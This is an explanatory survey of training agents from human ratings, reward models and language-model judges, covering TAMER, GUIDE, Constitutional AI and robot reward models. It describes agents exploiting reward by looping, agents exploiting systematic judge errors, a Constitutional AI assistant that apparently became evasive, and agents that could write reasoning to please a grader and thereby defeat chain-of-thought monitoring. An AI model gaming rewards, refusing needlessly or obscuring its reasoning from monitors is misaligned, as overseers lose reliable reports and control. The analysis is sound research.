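Deep COACH applied each rating mainly to the last one or two actions, while Deep TAMER spread each rating over a longer interval, which probably caused its left-right loops. Deep TAMER might have done much better with shorter intervals, so the result is better evidence about the two complete systems than about what ratings mean.

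### Why approval adds up to a loop

Reading ratings as reward causes a different problem. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step toward a goal and nothing for a step away. The agent is one step from the goal, where it will receive a final rating G and the episode will end. If it steps back instead, it gets 0 now, +1 for returning, 0 for stepping back again, and so on:

return from looping = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

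The agent finishes only if G is larger than this.

| Discount factor γ | Final rating needed to make finishing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 0.67 |
| 0.7 | more than 1.37 |
| 0.9 | more than 4.7 |
| 0.99 | more than 49.7 |
| 1 | no finite rating is enough |

With a final rating of +1, the agent finishes at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.7. In MacGlashan and colleagues' grid, the simulated trainer who rated by a fixed standard gave +1 for each correct step and +5 at the goal. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future reward, also avoided the goal there with γ = 0.99.

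If the trainer punishes every step away with −1, the agent gains nothing by looping. But people don't reliably do this. Knox and Stone report that eight of their Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game, yet all eight gave more approval than disapproval.

Knox and Stone tested whether trainers would adapt once they saw the agent going in circles. They had 42 people train agents in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Each agent used one of five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1 throughout its training. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents reached the goal the full five times. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7.

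The trainers did adapt, and at γ = 0.99 and above, most of them gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key worked. But adapting often wasn't enough, and at each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had the trainers with the highest ratios of reward to punishment. After training, 35 of the 42 fitted predictors contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

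In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone removed the incentive to stay away from the goal. When the agent reached it, the program returned the agent to the start and kept counting ratings as if the episode had not ended. The agent then loses no future approval by finishing, and a route through the goal can be the best choice if its average rating is higher than that of any loop that avoids the goal. With this change, agents did well at every discount factor below 1. At high discount factors, there was also evidence that they had learned where the goal was and not just the steps to it.

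This worked with a planner that recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an algorithm can usually update only states near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, performance dropped, apparently again because most ratings were positive. So far, adding up a trainer's ratings has worked only in small tasks where the agent can plan almost perfectly.

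### Mistaking advantage for reward

Ratings would be safe to add up if the trainer compared each action with the best available one, whatever the agent's current habits. In the example, A, B and C would then receive −2, −1 and 0. These ratings are *optimal advantages*. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others are negative, so no loop can have a positive total. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove that an agent that treats exact optimal advantages as reward still learns the best policy, whatever the discount factor.

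Errors in a fitted model can change how an agent with γ = 1 behaves. If the model's scores along some loop add up to even slightly more than zero, the agent circles forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent heads for the nearest way to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned scores with simply taking the highest-scoring action. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total and whether good play ends the task together predicted which method did better.

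Their models learned from simulated comparisons between pairs of short clips rather than from live ratings. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the scores' zero point, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any comparison's result. A trainer's rating keys do have a zero point, but a general lean toward approval could similarly shift the scores upward. If the scores are advantages, Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the summation and taking the action with the highest score, as TAMER already does.

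### The case for TAMER's reading

TAMER uses only the ranking of actions within a state, so a trainer's changing standard doesn't affect that ranking if the trainer rated those actions at about the same time.

Even when it doesn't cancel, a trainer who is still watching can correct the error. Suppose the agent in the example follows its predictor back to B. The trainer, now used to C, rates B −0.8. The average of B's two ratings falls to (0.9 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.05, below C's 0.2, and the agent returns to C after one bad choice. A predictor that gives recent ratings more weight corrects itself even faster. These corrections may partly explain why TAMER did well in Tetris and Deep TAMER in Bowling, even if their trainers' standards were rising. If a trainer does rate by a fixed standard, TAMER's interpretation of the ratings is correct.

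TAMER also keeps what the trainer taught as a model that other programs can query. As Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge, a TAMER agent depends less on how much feedback a person can give, provided that it has enough to fit an accurate model. When a COACH trainer leaves, only the policy remains, and nothing can rate the agent's next attempt. A model of advantages could do so, but it would need the agent's current policy as an input, along with the state and the action. Fitting one would require a trainer to rate the same actions under many different policies, which would be hard to do in a fifteen-minute session.

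For a short session with the trainer present, TAMER's reading is probably a good enough approximation. It becomes much riskier after the trainer leaves, because nobody is there to give B its −0.8.

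## Continuing training after the trainer leaves

A Deep TAMER agent has little left to learn from once its trainer leaves. Arakawa and colleagues showed this in simulations by cutting off all feedback after 30 episodes. The Deep TAMER agent stagnated, while their combined agent kept improving because it also learned from the game's reward. GUIDE also uses its second network, the simulator, to replace the missing ratings. It is hard to tell from the published results whether the simulator helps.

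### From mouse position to surrogate

GUIDE converts the position of the trainer's mouse into a rating between −1 and +1 for every decision the agent makes. According to Ji and Chen, who reused the data, ten ratings cover five seconds, so a ten-minute session yields about 1,200. That is nearly twice the rate at which Deep TAMER's trainers pressed keys, but some of the extra ratings only repeat an earlier judgment. A mouse that rests for three seconds produces six identical ratings. The ratings continue as if the trainer still held the same opinion, even if they have looked away, whereas TAMER doesn't learn from periods without feedback.

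The program then shifts every rating back in time by a fixed delay, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other two games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values by trying the task themselves. If a trainer in one of the faster games takes 1.5 seconds to react, the program assigns each rating to the decision after the one they meant. Deep TAMER's wide window would still have included the right decision, along with many wrong ones.

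Next, the program adds the rating to the game's reward:

reward = game's reward + rating

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, maximizes the sum of these rewards with γ = 0.99. An agent that maximizes the sum of human ratings at such a high discount factor can learn to go in circles, as it did in Mountain Car. Two of GUIDE's three games happen to prevent this because the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 when it reaches its target. A rating can't exceed +1, so the total reward for a step before the target is never above zero, and looping can't be worth more than finishing. If the penalty per step were smaller, looping could be worth more.

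The simulator takes a state and an action and predicts the rating. It shares image-processing layers with the agent's networks and has three more layers of its own. Training uses four-fifths of the trajectories to reduce the difference between predicted and actual ratings, and stops when the error on the remaining fifth no longer falls. At the handover, the simulator's prediction replaces the trainer's rating in the sum, while the game's reward continues as before.

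Holding out one trajectory in five guards against memorizing individual ratings, but it is a weak test of whether the simulator can replace the trainer. The held-out trajectories come from the same ten minutes as the rest, so the simulator has probably been trained on similar behaviour. After the trainer leaves, it has to rate whatever the agent learns next. Fitting the simulator on the first eight minutes and checking its predictions on the last two would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues report no error figure for either test.

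### Fifty trainers and three games

The 50 participants had no experience with the algorithms or the games. They rated agents in three games: a version of Bowling; Find Treasure, in which the agent searches a maze it can only partly see; and one-on-one hide-and-seek, in which the agent chases a scripted opponent through a maze. Each agent received ten minutes of human ratings before the handover, although Ji and Chen list only five for Bowling.

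Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with their version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, and with DDPG and a second standard algorithm, both of which learned from the game's reward alone. In the mazes, they also trained agents on a detailed reward written by experts, which they regarded as an upper bound.

In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and 50% higher than Deep TAMER's, apparently with the 15 trainers who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points. The paper uses both "percent" and "points", and the first two figures are probably percentage points too. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, though each measurement was the score of a single game.

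GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER is weak evidence about the effect of replacing a trainer. GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward, and their trainers gave continuous ratings instead of keypresses, so either difference could explain the lead.

Trainers with higher test scores tended to produce better agents. The paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between the two, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Without the correct figure, we can't tell how strong the relationship was.

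### Did the simulator help?

GUIDE seems to have gained much of its advantage before the handover. Zhang and colleagues report that it reached the level of the ordinary algorithms in half the training time, which would be at about ten minutes, just as the trainer left. GUIDE's agents were exploring the maze faster than DDPG's after two minutes of human feedback, but by the end of training DDPG's agents explored about as well as GUIDE's.

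If an agent keeps improving in the second ten minutes, either the simulated ratings or the game's reward could be responsible. None of the study's conditions separates their effects. The DDPG agents had no human ratings in the first period and no simulated ones in the second, so comparing them with GUIDE measures the combined effect of both kinds of rating. Arakawa and colleagues' agent had no surrogate, yet it kept improving using the game's reward after its feedback stopped.

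The direct evidence for the simulator is a figure showing its predictions for four steps in each of two trajectories it had not trained on. The predictions range from −0.41 to −0.27 in one trajectory and from +0.17 to +0.28 in the other, which ends with the agent reaching its target. The simulator appears to separate the better trajectory from the worse one, but its predictions vary little within each. A real trainer's ratings in the same figure go from −0.61 to +0.61 within one trajectory. Eight predictions picked for illustration can't establish a pattern, but if this one held, the simulator would mostly just change the penalty per step, say from −1 to −0.8, which gives an agent in a maze little information about which way to turn.

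A better experiment would save each agent at the ten-minute mark and continue training three copies of it:

| Second ten minutes | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| The trainer stays | Game's reward + live ratings |
| The simulator takes over | Game's reward + predicted ratings |
| Nobody rates | Game's reward only |

The difference between the first two rows shows how much performance is lost by replacing the trainer, and the difference between the last two shows how much the simulator adds. Suppose the success rates were 70% with the trainer, 65% with the simulator and 64% with no ratings. The simulator's agent would be within five points of the trainer's, but the agent with no ratings would be within six, so the simulator would have provided only a sixth of the trainer's improvement. If the rate with no ratings were 50% instead, the simulator would have provided three quarters of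 it.

DDPG learns from a buffer of past experience, which could distort the comparison if the buffer stores the summed reward, because older entries would include the trainer's ratings. If the trainer gave +0.3 on average, old experience in the third row would look better than new experience even when the behavior was no better. A fourth copy could receive the trainer's average rating at every step, which keeps the scale of the rewards but removes the information in the ratings. Only the first row requires the trainer to stay for another ten minutes.

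### Fitting a better surrogate

Ji and Chen came close to running this experiment. They took the agents and buffers saved at GUIDE's handover and continued training with different surrogates, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. They suspected that GUIDE's simulator fits the ratings poorly because trainers change their standards as the agent improves. To check, they compared moments in a session that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the ratings often differed widely. Random noise would also produce such inconsistent ratings. To show that standards changed, they would have needed to find that ratings of similar behaviour moved in a consistent direction over time.

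Their remedy is sensible either way. Instead of predicting each rating, they compare ratings that the trainer gave within the same five seconds. Two ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. The surrogate learns a score r for each short clip of behaviour, such that the probability of the trainer preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the trainer becomes stricter and rates everything 0.5 lower, both ratings in a pair fall by 0.5 and the comparison doesn't change. The method also produces many training comparisons from few ratings. A session of 1,200 ratings contains 1,191 overlapping windows of ten, each with 45 pairs, which gives 53,595 comparisons, though only 10,755 of the pairs are distinct.

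As with the comparisons that Knox and colleagues simulated, the drawback is that the scores have no fixed zero point. If they were all 2 higher, the total reward for a step in the maze could become positive and make wandering worthwhile. Designers who add such a score to a game's reward therefore have to set its level in some other way.

With the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, the new surrogates produced better agents than GUIDE's simulator in all three games. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's simulator in Find Treasure, which Ji and Chen attribute to noisy feedback from some individuals. Their second method has all 50 trainers' models vote on every pair. If 35 models favour A, 10 favour B and 5 favour neither, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75 in favour of A. A surrogate trained on these labels did better than both GUIDE's simulator and the individual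 surrogates, and in the mazes its agents also beat those trained on the experts' reward. Fitting one model to all the trainers' pooled data worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes.

Since the agents started from the same saved copies, these results show that the choice of surrogate affects later training. They don't show that GUIDE's simulator is better than no surrogate, because it could have held its agents back, and a better surrogate might only have done less harm. Harm seems unlikely for the voting method, given how well its agents did against the experts' reward, but it remains possible for GUIDE's original simulator. The only baseline without ratings was again a DDPG agent that had never had a trainer. Ji and Chen could have run the missing condition without recruiting anybody, by continuing to train the saved agents on the game's reward alone.

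### Using the surrogate as an adviser

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) includes the comparison that GUIDE lacks, on a much simpler task, Mountain Car. Knox and Stone froze the predictors from two people's TAMER sessions and used each to help a new agent learn from the game's reward. Only the predictor carried over from the trainer's session, so comparing this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the predictor isolates the predictor's effect. Of the eight ways they tried to combine the predictor with the reward, several beat both the ordinary learner and the original TAMER policy, in either total reward or final performance. The experiment shows that a frozen predictor can help, but two trainers and one small task are too few to show how often it will.

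One of the eight methods adds the predicted rating to the reward, as GUIDE does. Another leaves the reward unchanged and sometimes lets the predictor choose the action. The predictor chooses every action in the first episode, and its probability of choosing then shrinks by 2% per episode, to about 13% after 100 episodes. Knox and Stone wanted the predictor's influence to fade because human ratings are informative but flawed, while the game's reward defines the task. GUIDE keeps adding its simulated ratings at full strength until training ends, so any systematic error in the simulator stays in the agent's objective.

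A recent system also uses its learned model only to suggest actions. In Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, the trainer doesn't rate an action but indicates how to improve it, for example "more to the left". A network φ learns to predict these corrections. When the agent proposes an action, the program applies the predicted correction, then asks the network about the corrected action, and repeats this until the changes become small:

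aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

The agent carries out the final version and learns from the task's own reward, so a bad correction can waste an episode but doesn't change which results count as success. The agent gets corrections in every second episode, and none after a set number of episodes.

Schiavi and colleagues did include agents without guidance. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels reduced the training needed by about a third. In a navigation task, a simulated four-legged robot got a reward only for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. The unguided agent made little progress, while 350 to 500 labels were enough for the guided agent. When labels only marked actions as good or bad, five times as many were needed in billiards and almost ten times as many in navigation. These results are good evidence that a learned stand-in can speed up training, but a major limitation is that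 no person gave the labels in these comparisons.

### Scripted trainers

Researchers use phrases like "simulated human" for two different things. GUIDE's simulator learns from a particular person's ratings. The simulated human in Arakawa and colleagues' maze is a short program that checks whether each move reduces the distance to the exit. It reflects only the programmer's judgment, and because it ignores walls when measuring distance, it can punish the first step of a necessary detour.

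Scripts make experiments repeatable. Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each condition, which would be very expensive with human trainers. A script also provides the correct answer for every state and action, so researchers can measure a predictor's errors exactly. In CueLearner, a previously trained agent supplied the labels for billiards, and a path-planning program supplied them for navigation. The researchers gave feedback themselves only in the last experiment, where they collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions, but CueLearner describes its performance only qualitatively and doesn't compare it with an unguided robot.

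A script can run indefinitely, so it can also stand in for a trainer who stays. Schiavi and colleagues ran something close to the three-way comparison when they moved a trained navigation policy into a building with doorways and narrow corridors. The corrections applied while the robot was using its policy, not during training, and could change its direction by up to 180°.

| Source of corrections | Reached the goal | Collided |
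|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 4% |
| Model fitted to feedback | 61% | 21% |
| Path planner | 93% | 3% |

The paper's results table describes the feedback as human, but according to its methods section, the planner supplied the labels in every experiment except the one with the real robot. If so, the learned model made the robot worse at a task where the planner it was imitating would have made it much better. Some of that gap is probably because the labels give only a direction, while the planner can supply the whole action. The model did much better when the change was small. A sensor error of 15° had cut the success rate from 93% to 72%, and the model raised it to 82%, recovering about half of the loss.

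A script still can't show how a real trainer's ratings would have developed. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that feedback depends on the person's knowledge and tiredness, on the interface and on the agent. GUIDE's simulator, however, uses only the state and the action. During another ten minutes, a real trainer might become stricter or bored. A simulator that predicts a bored trainer's ratings badly could even train a better agent than that trainer would. The three-way experiment should therefore measure each agent's performance separately from how closely the simulator's predictions match the live ratings of the trainer who stayed.

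## Using reward models and language-model judges

GUIDE's simulator learned from ten minutes of one person's ratings. Researchers who need more data can collect judgments from many people, none of whom has to watch the agent live. A *reward model* learns from these judgments and supplies the agent's reward. Later, researchers also began to replace the human judges with language models that follow written instructions. Both changes make feedback far more plentiful, but the feedback reflects any particular person's wishes less directly.

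### Comparing clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced live ratings with comparisons. Their program shows a person two clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, judges them equally good or says the two can't be compared. The program discards the pairs that can't be compared and fits the reward model to the rest. Meanwhile, the agent keeps practising, with the model's predictions as its reward.

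The reward model scores every step and adds up the scores in each clip. It then predicts the person's choice from the two totals, using the same formula as Ji and Chen's surrogates. If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the sum of these penalties.

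People sometimes click the wrong clip, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. The prediction above becomes 0.9 · 0.73 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. This matters most when the choice is obvious. If A's total is 10 higher and someone picks B by mistake, the penalty is 3 with this assumption and 10 without it, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

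Comparisons also remove the delay problem that made Deep TAMER spread each keypress over 76 actions, because each answer is tied to specific clips, however long the person takes to give it. The answer still doesn't identify which moment in the clip the person liked. The formula uses only the totals, as the original TAMER's loss did, so the model needs many overlapping comparisons to distinguish the good steps from the rest.

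People averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. To teach an agent to drive level with other cars in the Atari game Enduro, the researchers made about 1,300 comparisons while the agent played 4 million frames. They made about one comparison every 3,000 frames, whereas Deep TAMER's trainers pressed a key about every 25 actions. Christiano and colleagues reported in the published abstract that about 0.1% of the agent's experience received feedback. They estimated that a typical Atari run required $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so reducing the human time further would have saved little.

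In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as an agent that learned from the true reward. Human answers were more useful in one task than those of a script that knew this reward, and in the others they were between half as useful and equally useful. Results in seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent beat a standard algorithm in Enduro, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking other cars, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each result with human answers comes from a single run. People kept comparing new clips throughout training, because agents that relied only on early comparisons sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

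These agents add up predicted rewards over time, which is what made Knox and Stone's agents go in circles. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem, apparently by accident. They wanted all the guidance to come from people, and ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent a hint about the task, so they removed such endings or hid them from the agent. An agent that sees no ending has no reason to avoid or hurry toward one, and adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which behaviour is best.

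As with Ji and Chen's votes, the majority's view wins. Suppose six people out of ten want an agent to drive cautiously and the other four want it to drive fast. Ignoring careless answers, the best prediction is a 0.6 probability that a person prefers cautious driving, which requires its total score to be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than that of fast driving. The agent maximizes the score, so it always drives cautiously, even though four of the ten people wanted it to drive fast.

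The people in these experiments were mostly contractors, who worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and weren't expressing their own wishes. For one simulated robot, the instruction to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright" made their answers more useful than the script's. So part of the standard was already written down, and the contractors had to apply it.

### Putting the standard in writing

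A language model can also apply written instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used one to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, follows the 2017 recipe with pairs of written replies instead of clips, and it typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons. Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful replies were, but they taught the assistant to be harmless with 182,831 comparisons made by a language model. Humans provided guidance on harm through a short list of principles, which the paper calls a constitution, and a few worked examples.

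Training began with a model that was helpful but willing to assist with harmful requests. The researchers had it criticize its own replies according to a principle, rewrite them, and then learn from the rewritten versions. After that came the comparisons. Each one went roughly as follows, with made-up probabilities:

1. The program takes a prompt that invites a harmful answer and has the assistant write two replies.
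2. It draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. It puts some solved examples, the conversation, the principle and the replies, labelled (A) and (B), into one text that ends with "The answer is:".
4. The judge, a language model, computes how probable each continuation is. Say it gives "(A)" a probability of 0.24 and "(B)" 0.56, with the remaining 0.20 on other words.
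5. The program ignores the other words and rescales, which gives 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30 for A and 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70 for B.
6. The reward model learns to predict these two numbers. In the preference formula, this takes a score for B that is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 higher than the score for A.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each new reply, and the judge is no longer used. Each reply is treated as a single action with nothing after it, so the discount factor has no effect and the score can be read as either a reward or an action value.

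Crowdworkers then talked to the finished assistants and judged those trained on AI comparisons significantly more harmless than those trained on human ones. The difference may not come from using AI labels, because the humans and the AI had different instructions when they made their comparisons. The humans simply chose the more harmless reply, which favoured refusals like "I can't answer that". In the final test, crowdworkers were told that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the older labels probably taught the assistant to be evasive. Human labels made under the new instructions might have trained an equally good assistant.

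### Choices in a judging call

Designers can ask for a comparison or a score. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. In simulated robot tasks, a reward model learned much better from a script's comparisons than from its exact scores, though in Atari neither was consistently better. But a comparison doesn't give a single output a reward until another model has turned many comparisons into scores.

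A direct score can serve as the reward immediately, but the judge needs a rubric that defines each number. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score videos of robots at work. A robot gets 1 if nothing relevant to the task has changed by the end, 3 if it has made good progress but broken a major requirement, 4 if it has missed one minor requirement, and 5 if it has met every requirement.

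Designers can also combine several verdicts. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. This reduces the effect of any one principle's wording, but if the judge is wrong about a topic, it will probably be wrong under all 16. A second model from a different developer is a better check for such errors, though it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

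It is less clear whether the judge should reason before it answers. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of replies in which they had chosen the better reply themselves. Written reasoning made larger models considerably more accurate, and averaging over five separate lines of reasoning raised accuracy slightly further. But the judge usually names a winner at the end of its reasoning, so the probability it then gives is close to 0 or 1 even when the replies are about equally good. To match a label of 0.99, the reward model needs a score difference of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, and assistants trained with such labels gave more extreme replies.

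To fix this, the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the difference to 0.41. This worked better, even though the labels then carried little information beyond which reply the judge preferred. When the judge answered without reasoning, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Using these probabilities unmodified worked much better than using labels of 0 and 1.

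The designers also decide what information the judge gets. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), human annotators read a court's opinion together with the dissent from the same case. Every language model in the study agreed with the annotators more when it received both texts together than when it received them separately. A sensible default is therefore to show the judge whatever the people it replaces would have seen.

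An important exception is the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write out before they act, which developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. If the judge also sees this reasoning, the agent can earn reward by writing reasoning that looks good to the judge. Developers may then no longer be able to tell from it what the agent is about to do.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that the guidelines say automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, and using a separate system to monitor agents' actions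 live.

OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, as described in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Even if no harm resulted, the incident shows that a rule about the judge's input is easy to break by accident, since someone has to apply it in every training environment.

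### How well judges agree with people

People disagree with each other, so we shouldn't expect a judge to match them perfectly. A fairer test is whether it agrees with a person about as often as a second person does. Researchers usually correct for lucky matches with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

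*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six people check whether model responses broke a particular rule. Each labelled 30 responses, and each response had two labellers, which makes 90 responses in all. The judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). Both figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%:

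(0.867 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.71

The judge differed from a person in 24 of 180 cases. If it had differed only as often as people differed from each other, the count would have been 20. For a yes-or-no question about a written rule, this judge was nearly as good as another person, although 90 responses are too few to show a small difference reliably.

Finer distinctions are harder to judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what AI models do when a user disagrees with them. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge, sorted responses into categories, and an expert also labelled 320 of them. For a four-option label describing what happened to the model's original claim, κ was 0.52 between the judge and the expert and 0.54 between two human coders. The study's interpretation is that the distinction itself is difficult, for people as well as for the judge.

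Another of its results makes me doubt that explanation.

When the two coders agreed on the four-way label, which should have been the clear cases, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84–96% for the study's other labels. Agreement rose to 85.2% when the only options were that the model kept its claim or dropped it. The judge could usually identify the broad outcome but often missed the finer distinction, a difference that the similar κ values don't show. A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reproduced the study's overall pattern. This supports using such judges to survey many responses, but it gives less support for using them in training, where every label can change the agent.

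The type of error matters too. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* let annotators and models answer "hard to say" on some questions. It found that most disagreements may reflect a model's reluctance to commit, and that models were less certain on questions that divided the annotators. As a training label, "hard to say" adds little information, while the opposite verdict pushes the agent the wrong way.

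A judge can agree with people 87% of the time whether its mistakes are random or systematic. If the other 13% are scattered at random, they partly average out, like the mislabelled actions in Deep TAMER. If they all concern one kind of response, such as a confident answer with an invented source, the agent receives the wrong reward every time it gives that response and can learn to exploit the error. The agreement rate is also measured on responses that existed before training, and the agent may soon produce different ones.

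### Judging a robot's attempts

The more direct test is to train an agent on a judge's scores and see how well it performs. Lee and colleagues did this with a real robot arm and *vision-language models*, which take images or video as well as text. The arm started with a policy that could attempt many tasks but rarely completed the two used in the test, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They improved the policy separately with each of three sources of reward: a person who marked every attempt as a success or a failure, and two models that each scored videos of the attempts from 1 to 5.

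| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is close to the three-way comparison that GUIDE lacks, since it includes the person, the substitute and the policy with neither. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained for this job, achieved 45 of the person's 70 percentage points of improvement on the monkey task and 70 of 80 on the second task. Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, achieved 5 of 70 and 35 of 80. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between RoboReward's 80% and the person's 90% on the second task is two trials and could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two models on the monkey task, where RoboReward succeeded ten times and Gemini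 twice.

The saving in human labour was small here. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to mark at least 86 attempts, perhaps an afternoon's work. A judge saves much more labour when there are hundreds of tasks or when training takes many thousands of attempts.

Lee and colleagues also compared 22 models on 2,831 robot videos whose scores people had checked. RoboReward 8B's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5's by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's by 0.91. If all five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average, and the two worst models did worse than that. Accuracy also varied between robots and camera views, with GPT-5's average error ranging from 0.28 on one set of videos to 1.37 on another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but a judge's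 average error over many robots is still weak evidence of whether it will work on a new one.

Public collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, which is part of the difficulty. A model trained on few failures can do well in training without checking whether the robot followed the instruction. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures, either by changing the instruction or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. When they left out both kinds of artificial failure, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On videos from a collection that already included real failures, the error hardly changed.

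In simulation, more accurate judges produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. Agents also learned faster from a model that scored progress than from one that only predicted success or failure. A progress score gives the agent some credit for nearly finishing, much as people in the Enduro experiment rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

All of these scores come at the end of an attempt, whereas a live trainer responds during it. *Large Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to the live trainer's role by adapting a vision-language model to score individual frames. The model estimates how far the task has progressed, whether it is complete, or which of two moments is further along. The paper used these scores to refine policies in simulation. On all four real tasks, which involved two kinds of robot, giving more weight to demonstrations with higher progress scores worked better than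 ordinary imitation.

Scoring every frame also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. *MARVL* (2026) describes a common method that multiplies the model's score by a weight and adds it to the task's own reward, much as GUIDE did with its simulator. The score is often the similarity between the camera image and the instruction, measured by CLIP, a model that represents pictures and sentences as lists of numbers. *MARVL* plots such scores for a robot that presses a button perfectly, and they don't follow its progress. An image of a gripper next to a button may match the phrase "press the button" about as well as an image of a gripper pressing it. A live trainer would know the difference and probably wouldn't lower their rating halfway through a perfect attempt.

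### Whose wishes the score reflects

Judges are useful mainly because of scale. If a person took half a minute to read and compare two replies, the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have taken about 1,500 hours. The standard is also much easier to change. When Bai and colleagues found their assistant overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions, they could rewrite the principles to discourage accusatory replies and have the model produce new labels. With human labels, they would have had to hire people again.

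A judge can also give reasons for its verdict, which a trainer's keypress doesn't include. If it marks a reply as harmful because it misread a joke, its written reasoning may show this, and the designer can clarify the instructions. But the reasons aren't always sound. Bai and colleagues report that their model's criticisms of its own replies were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. A judge can likewise explain a correct verdict badly, and even a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

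The main loss is the connection to a particular person. The 16 principles came from a few researchers, who say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should redevelop them. Checking a judge against people doesn't restore the connection, because those people have their own standards. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with three expert annotators on 1,994 answers, and acknowledges that the annotators were all from North America, which may have influenced their judgments.

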